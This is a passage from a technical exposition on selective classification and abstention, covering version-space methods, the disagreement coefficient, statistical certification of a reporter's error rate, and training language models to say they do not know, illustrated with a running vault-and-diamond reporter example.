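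Kivinen also showed that no finite sample is enough for rectangles. Suppose the diamond is safe only if the temperature and the humidity each lie within some unknown range, which forms a rectangle on a chart. If every sampled case is a NO, a tiny rectangle could contain any new reading and none of the sampled ones, so the learner can never rule out a YES for it. The rectangle learner in the co-training example avoided this problem because it only had to be certain of its positive answers. Kivinen found that the number of examples needed stays high even when they come from a uniform distribution.

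A more helpful teacher can further reduce the number of examples needed. *Bounded Memory Active Learning through Enriched Queries* (2021) lets the learner ask for more than labels. If a few of the teacher's replies always suffice to infer the rest, reliable learning needs only a factor of log(1/ε) more examples than ordinary learning. In the rectangle example, a teacher might reply "no, too hot" at 30 degrees, which also rules out every hotter reading.

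### The consistent selective strategy

El-Yaniv and Wiener study the same idea for any hypothesis class. Their consistent selective strategy (CSS) answers only when all hypotheses in the version space give the same label. It is the enumeration algorithm from KWIK learning, except that the version space stops shrinking when training ends.

In the realizable case CSS never errs, for the same reason that enumeration never does. The true rule fits every label, so it is in the version space, and any answer on which the whole version space agrees must be correct. This holds wherever the question comes from, so a change in the distribution can reduce coverage but cannot cause an error, as long as the class contains a rule that is right on both the labelled cases and the new questions.

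No error-free strategy answers more questions than CSS. Suppose that, given some training sample, another strategy answers a question x₀ on which CSS abstains. Two rules, h₁ and h₂, must then fit the whole sample and disagree on x₀. The strategy's answer contradicts at least one of them, say h₂. If h₂ is the true rule and the only possible questions are the sampled cases and x₀, there is some chance, perhaps tiny, that training produces the same cases. They would also have the same labels, because h₂ fits the sample. The strategy would then give the same answer to x₀ and be wrong, so it isn't certain to avoid errors.

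This result applies only to strategies that are certain never to err, for every distribution and every possible true rule in the class. Balsubramani notes that a strategy whose answers are all correct with high probability might abstain less.

El-Yaniv and Wiener point out that CSS can improve any existing reporter, including one that abstains based on ordinary confidence scores. In the realizable case, when the reporter abstains, a developer can use CSS's answer if it has one. This raises coverage without adding errors. They used the method to improve the risk-coverage curve of linear classifiers that abstain near the decision boundary.

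### Refitting with each label forced

Storing the version space is impossible if the class is infinite, but the learner only needs to know whether its rules disagree on the question at hand. It can find out by training twice:

1. Add the question to the training sample with the label YES, and look for a rule that fits everything.
2. Do the same with the label NO.
3. If both attempts succeed, abstain. If only one succeeds, give that label as the answer.

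In the bar example, a fight broke out with only Ann and Bob present. To decide about a night with only Carl and Dora, the learner first tries the label "fight". No rule fits, because the instigator would have to be present on both nights and nobody was. The label "peace" does fit, so the learner answers "peace". If neither label fits, no rule in the class can explain the training sample, and the developer knows that a training label is wrong or the class doesn't contain the true rule.

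For linear rules, refitting means checking whether a flat boundary can separate the YES cases from the NO cases. El-Yaniv and Wiener cite a test whose worst-case time is proportional to m · r³, where m is the number of cases and r is at most the number of features plus one. With 10,000 cases and 4,096 features, that is about 7 × 10^14 steps per refit, ignoring constants, and every question needs two refits.

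### How many questions remain unanswered

Take the scale from the KWIK discussion, where the diamond is in place whenever the reading exceeds an unknown threshold. Suppose readings are uniform between 0 and 1 and the developer has m labelled examples. CSS abstains between the highest reading labelled "gone" and the lowest labelled "present". If the threshold is not very close to either end, the expected distance from it to the nearest example on each side is about 1/(m + 1), so

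expected abstention ≈ 2/(m + 1).

With 999 examples, CSS abstains on an average of 0.2 per cent of questions, those that fall in the gap between examples that contains the threshold. The examples divide the line into 1,000 gaps with an average length of 0.1 per cent, but the threshold is more likely to fall in a longer gap, so the gap containing it is about twice the average length. In 95 per cent of samples, that gap is shorter than 0.48 per cent. An ordinary learner that puts its threshold in the middle of the gap answers every question and errs on about 0.05 per cent of them, so CSS gives up about four answers for each error it avoids. This low abstention rate depends on the questions being random, because under KWIK rules an adversary could force endless abstentions on this class.

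For any finite class H, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

abstention ≤ (|H| · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

The proof bounds the probability that the version space is a group of rules that agree on less than a share 1 − ε of questions. A training case on which such a group disagrees eliminates at least one member, so the whole group remains only if its members agree on all m cases. The probability of this is at most (1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−εm). There are at most 2^|H| such groups, so the probability that the version space is one of them is at most 2^|H| · e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound.

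With 1,024 rules, 71,278 examples guarantee at most 1 per cent abstention with 95 per cent confidence. This is far below the million in Rivest and Sloan's calculation, but 72 times what an ordinary learner needs for a 1 per cent error rate. The gap widens quickly with more rules because the number of examples grows with the logarithm of the class size in ordinary learning, but with the class size itself in the CSS bound. For rules that take 100 bits to specify, ordinary learning needs about 7,200 examples, while the CSS bound requires about 9 × 10^31.

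For some classes of rules, no proof could lower the bound much. El-Yaniv and Wiener show this with rules like those for the hatch that opens at a single unknown setting, where each "closed" label eliminates only one rule. With 1,024 such rules and 10,000 examples, their bound caps abstention at 7.1 per cent, and they construct a distribution for which abstention is at least 1.3 per cent in one sample out of twenty.

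For infinite classes, CSS may have no coverage at all. El-Yaniv and Wiener place the questions evenly along two arcs that bulge towards each other, with every YES on one arc and every NO on the other. Many straight lines separate the arcs, and an ordinary learner would soon find one with a very low error rate. However, CSS can answer YES only inside the polygon whose corners are the sampled YES cases, and this polygon touches the arc only at those corners. Any new point between two corners lies slightly outside the polygon, where a line could separate it from its neighbours and put it with the NO cases. CSS abstains on every new question, however large the sample.

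Other distributions are kinder. If the questions come from a mixture of a fixed number of Gaussians (bell-shaped clouds of points) and a linear rule labels them perfectly, abstention is at most of the order of

(log m)^(d²) / (m · δ^((d+3)/2)),

where d is the number of features. This goes to zero as m grows, but for large d it takes an absurd amount of data. With a million examples, (log m)^(d²)/m is 3.6 per cent for two features and over 18,000 for three, so the bound is already meaningless there. Actual coverage may be much better than the bound. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) typically tightens El-Yaniv and Wiener's bounds by at least a logarithmic factor.

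### The disagreement coefficient

The number of rules predicts coverage poorly. There are infinitely many thresholds, yet CSS abstains on only 0.2 per cent of questions after 999 examples. Coverage depends more on how widely the disagreements among almost-correct rules are spread across questions, which Steve Hanneke's disagreement coefficient measures. For a given r, the almost-correct rules are those that differ from the true rule on at most a share r of questions, and Δ(r) is the share of questions on which at least two of them disagree. The coefficient θ is the largest value of Δ(r)/r, usually taken over all r above some small cut-off.

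For thresholds, the rules within r of the truth lie up to r on either side, so they disagree on a fraction 2r of the questions and θ = 2. For the hatch with 1,024 equally likely settings, any two rules differ on only two settings, so every rule is within 2/1,024 of the truth. Together the rules disagree on all 1,024 settings, so θ = 512. On the two arcs, the sliver that a line misclassifies can be anywhere, however small it is, so the ratio grows without limit as r shrinks.

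*Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2015) reports values of θ for other classes. For linear rules through the origin, with questions spread evenly in all directions, θ is at most on the order of √d. For many combinations of class and distribution, θ is infinite without a cut-off.

The coefficient θ converts ordinary error bounds into bounds on coverage. After m noise-free examples, every surviving rule is wrong on at most roughly D/m of all questions, ignoring logarithms, where D is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of questions that the class can label in every possible way. The surviving rules then disagree on at most about θ · D/m of all questions. For thresholds, D = 1 and θ = 2, which gives 2/m and matches the direct calculation.

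*A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (2014) uses another quantity, the size of the smallest subset of the sample that leaves the same version space as the whole sample. A developer can look for this subset in the data. For a threshold, it consists of the two examples on either side of the gap. If the subset's size grows slowly as the sample grows, the disagreement coefficient is also well behaved.

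In active learning, the learner chooses which cases a person labels. A simple active learner looks at unlabelled cases one at a time and requests a label only when the rules in its version space disagree about the case. It ends with the same version space as a learner that sees every label, because it could already infer the labels it skipped. On the scale, after i readings the next one falls in the gap with probability about 2/(i + 1). Adding these probabilities over 999 readings gives about 14 requests if the true threshold is in the middle. The vault's owner would pay for about 14 inspections instead of 999 and get the same reporter. With the hatch, each "closed" label reveals almost nothing about the other settings, so the saving is small.

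Gelbhart and El-Yaniv (2017), in *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient*, prove that three conditions are equivalent, up to logarithmic factors and an allowance for the errors of the best rule: abstention shrinks as fast as 1/m, the disagreement coefficient stays small, and an active learner of this kind makes exponentially fewer label requests. A developer who finds that active learning hardly reduces the labelling work should therefore expect a cautious reporter to abstain often.

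### When no rule in the class is perfect

If labels are noisy or the class omits the truth, the version space may be empty or may have lost the best rule. Wiener and El-Yaniv, who first treated this case in *Agnostic Selective Classification* (2011), replace it with a larger set. Their low-error selective strategy (LESS) finds the rule with the fewest training errors and keeps every rule whose training error rate exceeds that minimum by no more than

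4 · √[(2D · ln(2em/D) + ln(8/δ)) / m], where e ≈ 2.718.

The reporter keeps a set of candidate rules and answers when they all agree. With high probability the set contains the best rule in the class, so every answer matches that rule's answer. This property is called pointwise competitiveness.

The allowance makes LESS abstain often. Suppose a faulty inspection flips each label on the scale with probability 10 per cent, and the developer has 10,000 examples. The allowance is then 21 percentage points. A threshold that is wrong about a share s of readings makes only 0.8 · s more errors on the noisy labels, so LESS keeps every threshold within about 0.26 of the true one and abstains on 52 per cent of questions. CSS with clean labels would abstain on about 0.02 per cent. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv's improved version uses an allowance that shrinks when the best rule makes few errors, and in this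 example it abstains on about 17 per cent of questions, or 1.5 per cent with a million examples.

Abstention falls towards zero here because any threshold almost as accurate as the best one is also close to it. Wiener and El-Yaniv assume a general form of this condition. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv object that it is unlikely to hold in noisy settings, where several quite different rules may tie for best. If they do, the learner can never answer where those rules disagree. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv's own bound does not need the condition, but one of its terms is proportional to the best rule's error rate and does not disappear with more data.

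LESS can also work by training the learner twice for each question, once freely and once while forced to give the opposite answer. The learner abstains if the second run's training error exceeds the first's by no more than the allowance. Finding the rule with the fewest errors is computationally hard when no rule is perfect, so Wiener and El-Yaniv used an approximation based on support vector machines, a standard type of classifier. The proof does not cover this approximation, but on medical datasets the approximation consistently outperformed abstaining near the decision boundary.

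Matching the best rule is weaker than being right, because the best rule may be wrong. Suppose the class contains only thresholds on the vault's floor sensor, and thieves hack the sensor in 3 per cent of plans. Every good threshold makes the same mistake on those plans, so the learner answers that the diamond is there instead of abstaining. If it abstains on another 10 per cent of plans, where the best threshold is right, it makes 3 errors in every 90 answers. Its selective risk is 3.3 per cent, higher than the best threshold's 3 per cent error rate without abstention. As with a KWIK bound, a class whose only rule is bad gives full coverage. A specification that uses this guarantee therefore needs a separate limit on the best rule's errors among the answered questions.

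Other methods try to limit errors directly. El-Yaniv and Wiener describe one that Freund, Mansour and Schapire devised in 2004. It takes a weighted vote among rules, giving more weight to those with fewer training errors, and abstains when the vote is close. If the best rule errs on 1 per cent of questions, the vote errs on at most about 2 per cent and abstains on at most about 5 per cent, plus terms that shrink with more data. *Reliable Agnostic Learning* (2009) also makes no assumption about the true rule. One of its algorithms learns linear rules that avoid both false positives and false negatives by sometimes abstaining, though only under particular distributions.

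### Neural networks

A class can be so flexible that its members disagree almost everywhere. Sloan (1989), in *Computational Learning Theory*, observes that if any set of cases could be the true set of positives, and all such sets were equally likely, a learner would have no basis for induction. Linear rules on 4,096 internal values of a predictor come close to this when data are limited. They can label 4,097 points in every possible way, unless the points all lie in one hyperplane. With 4,096 or fewer labelled cases, some rule that fits the data therefore gives each label to any new question, so CSS always abstains. If the predictor's states were spread evenly in all directions, θ would be about 64, and reducing abstention to 10 per cent would take about 64 × 4,096 / 0.1 = 2.6 million labelled cases, ignoring constants and logarithms.

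A large neural network is so flexible that a developer can usually train it to fit either label on one more case. CSS over all such networks is therefore error-free but useless, because it abstains on most new cases. Developers often train several networks and abstain when the networks disagree. This resembles CSS but checks only a few members of the version space. Even if the networks were drawn at random from the version space and 1 in 100 of its members gave a different answer, ten networks would all agree about 90 per cent of the time.

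Mislabelled cases cause a different failure because, as in KWIK learning, one wrong label is enough to eliminate the true rule. If each label has a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that 10,000 labels are all correct is about 1 in 22,000. With a small class of rules, the error may be detectable because no rule fits the whole sample, but a flexible network fits the wrong label along with the rest, so the error goes unnoticed. Rivest and Sloan note that their procedure can tolerate some noise, with a weaker guarantee.

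A learner can rely on correct labels even if an adversary chooses the cases, because the true rule always fits them. Heinzler (2025), in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, studies abstaining learners that face such an adversary and points out that if labels are noisy, a learner can't rely on any single one.

A developer can restore coverage by allowing only simple networks, but a narrower class is more likely to omit the correct rule, and then its members can all give the same wrong answer. A wider class lowers coverage. For instance, if it contains both the direct translator and the human simulator, CSS can answer only where the two agree. For networks of practical size, nobody can list the rules that training might produce or show that one of them is always right, so a developer who wants a guarantee has to measure the error rate on labelled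 cases held back from training.

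## Certifying an error rate for a reporter already trained

The trained reporter answers each held-out question and gives a confidence score. The tester, who knows the right answers, looks for a threshold above which few of the reporter's answers are wrong. The owner sets δ and the highest acceptable selective risk, r*, in advance, perhaps basing r* on how much harm an error would do. The tester must find a threshold such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the selective risk on future questions is at most r*. The probability is over the random draw of the held-out questions, called the calibration set. The method uses only answers and scores from the reporter, so it works for a neural network of any size and needs no hypothesis class.

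If we choose the lowest threshold at which the error rate on the calibration set meets the target, the error rate on new cases will exceed the target about half the time, because the calibration set is as likely to underestimate the error rate as to overestimate it. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) tested this method in *Trust or Escalate*, using GPT-4 as a judge of chatbot replies and a target of 85 per cent agreement with human raters. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the chosen threshold met the target on new cases only 54 per cent of the time.

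### How many answers a certificate needs

Suppose the tester fixes the threshold before seeing any labels, and the reporter then answers n of the held-out questions and gets k wrong. The exact binomial bound, also known as the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the error rate b at which a reporter would make k or fewer errors with probability only δ. It solves

Σ C(n, j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(n − j) = δ, summing over j from 0 to k.

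If k = 0, this becomes (1 − b)^n = δ. For δ = 0.05, b is about 3/n, because ln 20 is about 3. If a reporter makes no errors in 300 answers, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its error rate is therefore about 1 per cent. Certifying a limit of 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 answers without an error.

These counts include only answered questions, so the number the tester must ask depends on coverage. The last two columns below apply to the 0.1 per cent limit.

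| Errors among the answers | Answers needed for a 1% limit | Answers needed for a 0.1% limit | Questions to ask at 30% coverage | Questions to ask at 1% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 3,000 | 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,740 | 15,800 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,290 | 21,000 | 629,000 |
| 5 | 1,049 | 10,510 | 35,000 | 1,051,000 |
| 10 | 1,693 | 16,960 | 56,500 | 1,696,000 |

The first row gives the smallest possible test, which a good reporter can easily fail. If the reporter's true error rate is 0.05 per cent, half the limit, it has only a 22 per cent chance of making no errors in 3,000 answers. A tester who wants a 90 per cent chance of certifying this reporter needs about 25,500 answers.

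A reporter that answers very few questions is therefore very hard to certify. If it answers 10 of 1,000 questions, all correctly, its observed selective risk is zero, but the 95 per cent upper limit is 26 per cent. A reporter that answers one question in a million would need about three billion questions for a 0.1 per cent limit, and one that always abstains can never be certified.

A coverage floor is still necessary. Abstentions don't affect selective risk, so with a fixed threshold the tester has to label only the answered questions. If a simulator can generate vault plans easily, asking about 300,000 of them may take little effort, and a reporter that answers only 1 per cent of them can be certified with 3,000 labels.

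### The SGR algorithm

The tester usually wants to use the data to choose the threshold as well. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, gave a procedure for this called selection with guaranteed risk, or SGR:

1. Run the trained model on the m calibration questions and rank them by confidence.
2. Put the threshold in the middle of the ranking, so that the model answers the more confident half.
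3. Count the errors among those answers and calculate the exact binomial bound, replacing δ with δ/K, where K is log₂ m rounded up.
4. If the bound is below r*, lower the threshold to halfway down the rest of the ranking. If not, raise it to halfway up.
5. Continue halving the interval until K thresholds have had their turn, then return the last threshold and its bound.

Dividing δ by K corrects for the number of thresholds tried. With 15 independent tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of wrongly passing a bad threshold, the chance of at least one wrong pass would be 54 per cent. The real chance is lower because thresholds on the same calibration set share most of their cases, but limiting each test's chance of a wrong pass to δ/15 keeps the overall chance within δ however the tests are related. With δ = 0.05 and 15 thresholds, the number of error-free answers needed for a 0.1 per cent limit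 rises from 3,000 to 5,700.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested SGR on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, using about 25,000 images for calibration and as many for testing. They counted an answer as right if the true category was among the network's five best guesses. With a 2 per cent target and δ = 0.001, a ResNet-50 network answered 59.4 per cent of the test images with an error rate of 1.9 per cent. An older network, VGG-16, answered 53.5 per cent. When only the best guess counted, ResNet-50 answered 25.9 per cent at the same target.

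The result showed in 2017 that a deep network could have a useful certificate, but the published bounds look too low. ResNet-50 made about 269 errors on the roughly 14,800 calibration images it answered. The exact formula with δ = 0.001/15 then gives an upper limit of about 2.3 per cent, but the paper reports 2.0. A limit of 2.0 per cent corresponds to roughly 95 per cent confidence at a single threshold. The error rate on the test images was below the target, but a true 99.9 per cent certificate would have required lower coverage.

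The search itself also has weaknesses. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, point out that selective risk can rise and fall as the threshold moves, so a binary search may not find a threshold that meets the target. For example, the ten-question reporter whose risk-coverage curve appeared earlier has an observed risk of 14.3 per cent at 70 per cent coverage and 20 per cent at 50 per cent coverage. A search for 15 per cent risk that starts at 50 per cent coverage moves to stricter thresholds and never tries the one at 70 per cent coverage, where the observed risk is below the target. SGR returns its last threshold even if that threshold failed, so the tester must compare the returned bound with the target. The proof also treats each threshold as fixed, although the search uses the labels to pick the next one.

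SGR remains in use. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), for example, applies it to identifying molecules from mass spectra.

### Other ways to choose the threshold

A fixed grid avoids both problems with the search. *I-CALM* (2026), a paper on abstention in language models, fixes 101 thresholds before looking at the calibration data, tests each one at δ/101, and keeps the most permissive one that passes. With δ = 0.05, certifying an error limit of 0.1 per cent then requires at least 7,600 error-free answers.

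A tester can avoid the correction by choosing the threshold on one set of labelled questions and testing it once on another. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) proves a guarantee of this kind. The minimum for the test is again 3,000 answers, but the first set needs labels too.

Fixed-sequence testing needs neither a correction nor a second set if the tester lists the thresholds in advance. The tester starts with the strictest threshold, tests each one at the full δ, stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed. To certify any bad threshold, the procedure must first pass the earliest bad one on the list, which happens with probability at most δ. This holds even if selective risk rises and falls along the list.

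Fixed-sequence testing can stop at its first step, because the strictest threshold may let through only five answers, too few to pass even if none is wrong. In *Certified by Abstention*, Balaji (2026) therefore starts further down the list, at a threshold that lets through enough answers. For a target error rate of 10 per cent and δ = 0.10, a single test needs at least 22 error-free answers. With a grid of 20 thresholds and the usual correction, each test needs at least 51.

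Some researchers skip the correction. *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification* (2026) scans every calibration score with bounds that are valid for only one threshold at a time, and disclaims any finite-sample guarantee. Its thresholds may work well on test data, but they are not certified.

### Conformal abstention and what it limits

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that use held-out cases to attach guarantees to any model's outputs. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues applied a version called conformal risk control to a language model that may decline to answer. They leave the model unchanged and calibrate only the abstention threshold. The model answers a question several times, and its confidence score depends on how many of the answers agree. The tester then picks the lowest threshold for which

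(wrong answers on the calibration set + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the target and n is the number of calibration questions, including those on which the model abstains. With 999 questions and a 1 per cent target, the rule permits nine wrong answers.

The proof assumes that the calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Cards from a well-shuffled deck are exchangeable, even though each card drawn changes the odds for the next. The new question is then equally likely to be any of the n + 1 questions. The extra 1 in the formula allows for the worst case, in which the model gets the new question wrong, so the average chance of a wrong answer is at most α. The proof fails if the calibration questions concern simple plans and the new one concerns a complicated plan, or if a planner searches for plans that the reporter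 approves. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) warns against quoting such bounds without this assumption.

This method gives a marginal guarantee, which limits the number of wrong answers per question asked. SGR gives a selective guarantee, which limits the number of wrong answers per answer given. Suppose a reporter receives 1,000 questions, answers 10 and gets 5 of those wrong. Its marginal rate is 0.5 per cent, which meets a marginal target of 1 per cent, but its selective risk is 50 per cent. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues acknowledge that always abstaining has zero loss, and they look for the threshold that meets the target with the fewest abstentions.

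The marginal guarantee is correspondingly easy to obtain. A target of 0.1 per cent requires only 999 calibration questions with no wrong answers, so a reporter that always abstains will always pass. The selective risk is the marginal rate divided by the coverage, so at 1 per cent coverage, a marginal rate of 0.1 per cent allows a selective risk of 10 per cent.

The conformal limit also differs in being an average over calibration sets. The average can be 1 per cent when half of all calibration sets lead to a threshold with no errors and the other half to one with a 2 per cent error rate. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues note that a general inequality turns the average into a weak high-probability limit of α/δ. With α = 1 per cent and δ = 5 per cent, the limit is 20 per cent. They also test stronger versions, which replace the formula above with an upper confidence bound.

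Conformal risk control does not extend directly to selective risk, because its proof requires that the loss never rise as the threshold gets stricter. The marginal rate meets this condition because raising the threshold never adds wrong answers, but selective risk can rise, as it did for the ten-question reporter. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, addresses this with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one and α for an abstention. The average loss is then at most α exactly when the selective risk is. He proves that the guarantee holds up to an extra term β, which is small if removing one calibration case barely changes the threshold.

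On ImageNet, with 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90 per cent, Angelopoulos estimated β at 0.006. A ResNet-152 network's accuracy on the images it answered averaged just below 90 per cent without a correction for β and just above 90 per cent with it. A high-probability method with δ = 0.1 was considerably more cautious. Angelopoulos estimated β by resampling the calibration set, and there is no proof yet that this is always accurate.

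| Method | Rate it limits | When the limit holds | A reporter that always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal abstention with the formula above | Wrong answers per question asked | On average over calibration sets | Passes |
| The repair by Angelopoulos | Wrong answers per answer given, up to β | On average over calibration sets | Passes, with a loss of exactly α |
| Fixed grid or fixed-sequence testing | Wrong answers per answer given | For all but a share δ of calibration sets | Gets no certificate |

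*LEC* (2025) argues that high-probability methods are often too conservative and that limiting the average error rate instead lets a system give more answers. This is reasonable for a company that recalibrates hundreds of systems and cares about their combined error rate. But the vault's owner has one reporter and one calibration set, and gains little from knowing that other calibration sets would have produced better thresholds.

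A method's name does not show which guarantee it gives. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) and *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) both use "conformal abstention" for methods with a selective guarantee, which controls errors among the answers given. In the 2026 paper, an average of 75 per cent of the method's answers were correct across six datasets. Its formula treats the model's accuracy on the calibration set as its true accuracy, so the guarantee is only approximate when that set is small.

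### Results on language models

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, tested seven models on two sets of questions. They estimated confidence by sampling ten answers to each question and measuring how much their meanings varied, and they repeated each experiment with 100 random splits into calibration and test halves. With a target error rate of 5 per cent, LLaMA-3.1-8B answered 71.6 per cent of the questions in TriviaQA with an error rate of 4.2 per cent, compared with 11.5 per cent if it had answered them all. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test where its overall error rate was 27.1 per cent, it had to abstain much more often.

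The TriviaQA result depended heavily on using the exact binomial bound. With Hoeffding's inequality, which is simpler but looser, the same model had no passing threshold in 52 of the 100 splits and answered 53.4 per cent of questions in the other 48.

These results are useful measurements, but the method's proof does not quite cover them. Dong and Shinnou prove their theorem for a fixed grid with the usual correction. Their algorithm scans every calibration score at the full δ and continues after failures, where fixed-sequence testing would have to stop.

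Jung and colleagues used fixed-sequence testing. They had three language models judge which of two chatbot replies was better, starting with the cheapest, Mistral-7B. If its confidence was below its threshold, the case went to GPT-3.5, and then to GPT-4 if GPT-3.5's confidence was also too low. If GPT-4's confidence was below its threshold as well, the system abstained. With 500 calibration cases and δ = 0.1, the system met its target of 85 per cent human agreement in 91 per cent of runs. Without abstention, GPT-4 agreed with people about 78 per cent of the time. GPT-4 made only 17.5 per cent of the system's judgments.

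| Study | System and data | Target error | Achieved error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and Shinnou | LLaMA-3.1-8B on TriviaQA | 5% | 4.2% | 71.6% |
| Dong and Shinnou | LLaMA-3.1-8B on CommonsenseQA | 5% | 4.1% | 39.1% |
| Jung and colleagues | Three judges on ChatArena | 15% | 14.2% | 63.2% |
| Balaji | Qwen3.5-4B with a probe, on GSM8K | 16% | About 8.5% | 72% |

In the third row, an error means a disagreement with human raters. That standard suits a judge of chatbot replies but would be wrong for the vault, where a human simulator could pass without ever abstaining.

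Automatic grading causes a milder version of the same problem. Dong and Shinnou count a TriviaQA answer as correct if its similarity to the reference answer is above a cut-off. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked such graders by hand on 100 questions from a dataset with longer answers, and found that a standard word-overlap score misgraded 45. They used a language model as the grader instead, and set its cut-off so that the measured error rate would be, on average, at most 5 percentage points below the true one. A gap of that size may be acceptable for a 20 per cent target, but it makes a 0.1 per cent certificate meaningless.

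### Certificates that are rarely issued

The certification procedure can itself abstain, by finding no threshold that passes. Balaji shows that this weakens the guarantee for the certificates it does issue. If the procedure issues a certificate for a share P of calibration sets, then

probability that an issued certificate is wrong ≤ δ / P.

With δ = 0.10, the limit is 20 per cent if the procedure issues certificates half the time. If it issues them a tenth of the time or less, every certificate could be wrong.

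Balaji confirmed this in simulations where the true error rates were known. In one setting, the standard grid method issued a certificate in only 0.4 per cent of trials, and 69 per cent of those certificates were wrong. The method still easily satisfied its overall guarantee because it almost always declined to issue a certificate. For most of the wrong certificates, the true error rate was typically only 4 to 12 per cent above the target, so a certificate for 8 per cent might be issued when the true rate was 9 per cent. Dong and Shinnou's results include a similar case, in which the older model Vicuna-7B had a passing threshold at the 5 per cent target in only one of 100 splits of TriviaQA, and its error rate there was 5.7 per cent.

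Small calibration sets make this common. Balaji also tested seven open models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with 67 to 158 calibration problems per model. The target error rate was three quarters of each model's ordinary rate. For 15 of the 21 combinations of model and confidence signal, the grid method issued a certificate at most 10 per cent of the time. Fixed-sequence testing with the later starting point reduced the number of such combinations to 4. It also raised average coverage from 5 to 16 per cent, counting a missing certificate as zero coverage.

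The choice of confidence signal also made a large difference. A linear probe on the model's internal state gave about 1.8 times the coverage of a score based on the probabilities of the words in the answer. The target in this comparison was the ordinary error rate, as in the last row of the table above, so answering everything would also have met it. The result is encouraging for reporters, although every problem here had a known answer to train the probe on.

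The tester can estimate the chance of getting a certificate before collecting labels. In a simulation with an ordinary error rate of 16 per cent and a target of 12 per cent, Balaji varied the probability that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. When this probability was 0.76, about 200 calibration problems were enough for a certificate in most trials, and about 500 were enough for coverage of one half. When it was 0.66, even 3,000 problems gave coverage below one half. Improving the confidence ranking may therefore be a more efficient way to get a certificate than collecting more labels.

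### One certificate for each kind of question

An overall certificate does not limit the error rate on any particular kind of question. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) certifies each group separately, dividing δ among the groups, and drops any group that has too few calibration cases to pass even with no errors. For the 20 kinds of vault plan considered earlier, limiting the error rate to 0.1 per cent on every kind, with 95 per cent confidence overall, requires at least 6,000 error-free answers per kind, or 120,000 in total. Rare kinds of tampering may never occur often enough to provide that many.

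Each certificate also applies only to the system the tester measured. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* states that its own guarantee covers the complete frozen pipeline, so a developer who retrains the reporter or changes its prompt needs a new test. A developer who trains ten versions, tests them all on the same calibration set and keeps whichever one passes has to divide δ by ten. This raises the minimum number of error-free answers for a 0.1 per cent limit from 3,000 to 5,300.

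## Training language models to say they do not know

If no threshold passes certification, or the one that passes lets through too few answers, the developer has to change the training. Most of the evidence on how to do this comes from language models that answer factual questions. The main problem there is hallucination, which means producing plausible but false statements.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

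Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare a language model to a student taking an exam that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who has no idea when someone's birthday is has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point by guessing a date, but no chance by leaving the answer blank. Kalai and colleagues prove that under such grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes. They found this kind of grading in nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined.

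A model learns to guess when its training scores an abstention the same as a wrong answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with retrieved documents. In one run, the model received +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong answer or an abstention. Its right answers rose from 48.8 to 60.3 per cent, and its abstentions fell from 7.7 to 0.2 per cent.

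Some errors originate earlier, in pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on them by using the model as a classifier. Suppose each question has at most V valid responses, including "I don't know", and at least E plausible wrong ones. Take an equal mix of valid responses from the training data and randomly chosen wrong ones, and classify a response as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. If this procedure misclassifies a share m of the mix, then

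error rate ≥ 2m − V/E − δ.

Here δ measures miscalibration, the difference between the total probability that the model gives to responses above the cut-off and their total probability in the training data. Ordinary pretraining should make δ small, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would improve its training score.

For birthdays, V is 2 (the right date and "I don't know") and E is 364 (the wrong dates). If the classifier is wrong on 10 per cent of the mix, the model's rate of stating wrong dates must be at least 19.5 per cent minus δ. For facts with no pattern to learn, this minimum error rate is roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data.

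Under the theorem, a model can still avoid all errors by always abstaining, because its δ is then large. If a tenth of the training responses are "I don't know", such a model has a δ of 0.9, and the theorem's lower limit on errors falls to zero or below. Later training can therefore remove errors that remain after pretraining, provided it rewards the right behaviour.

### Announcing the price of a mistake

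Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence threshold t. A right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t). A model with probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

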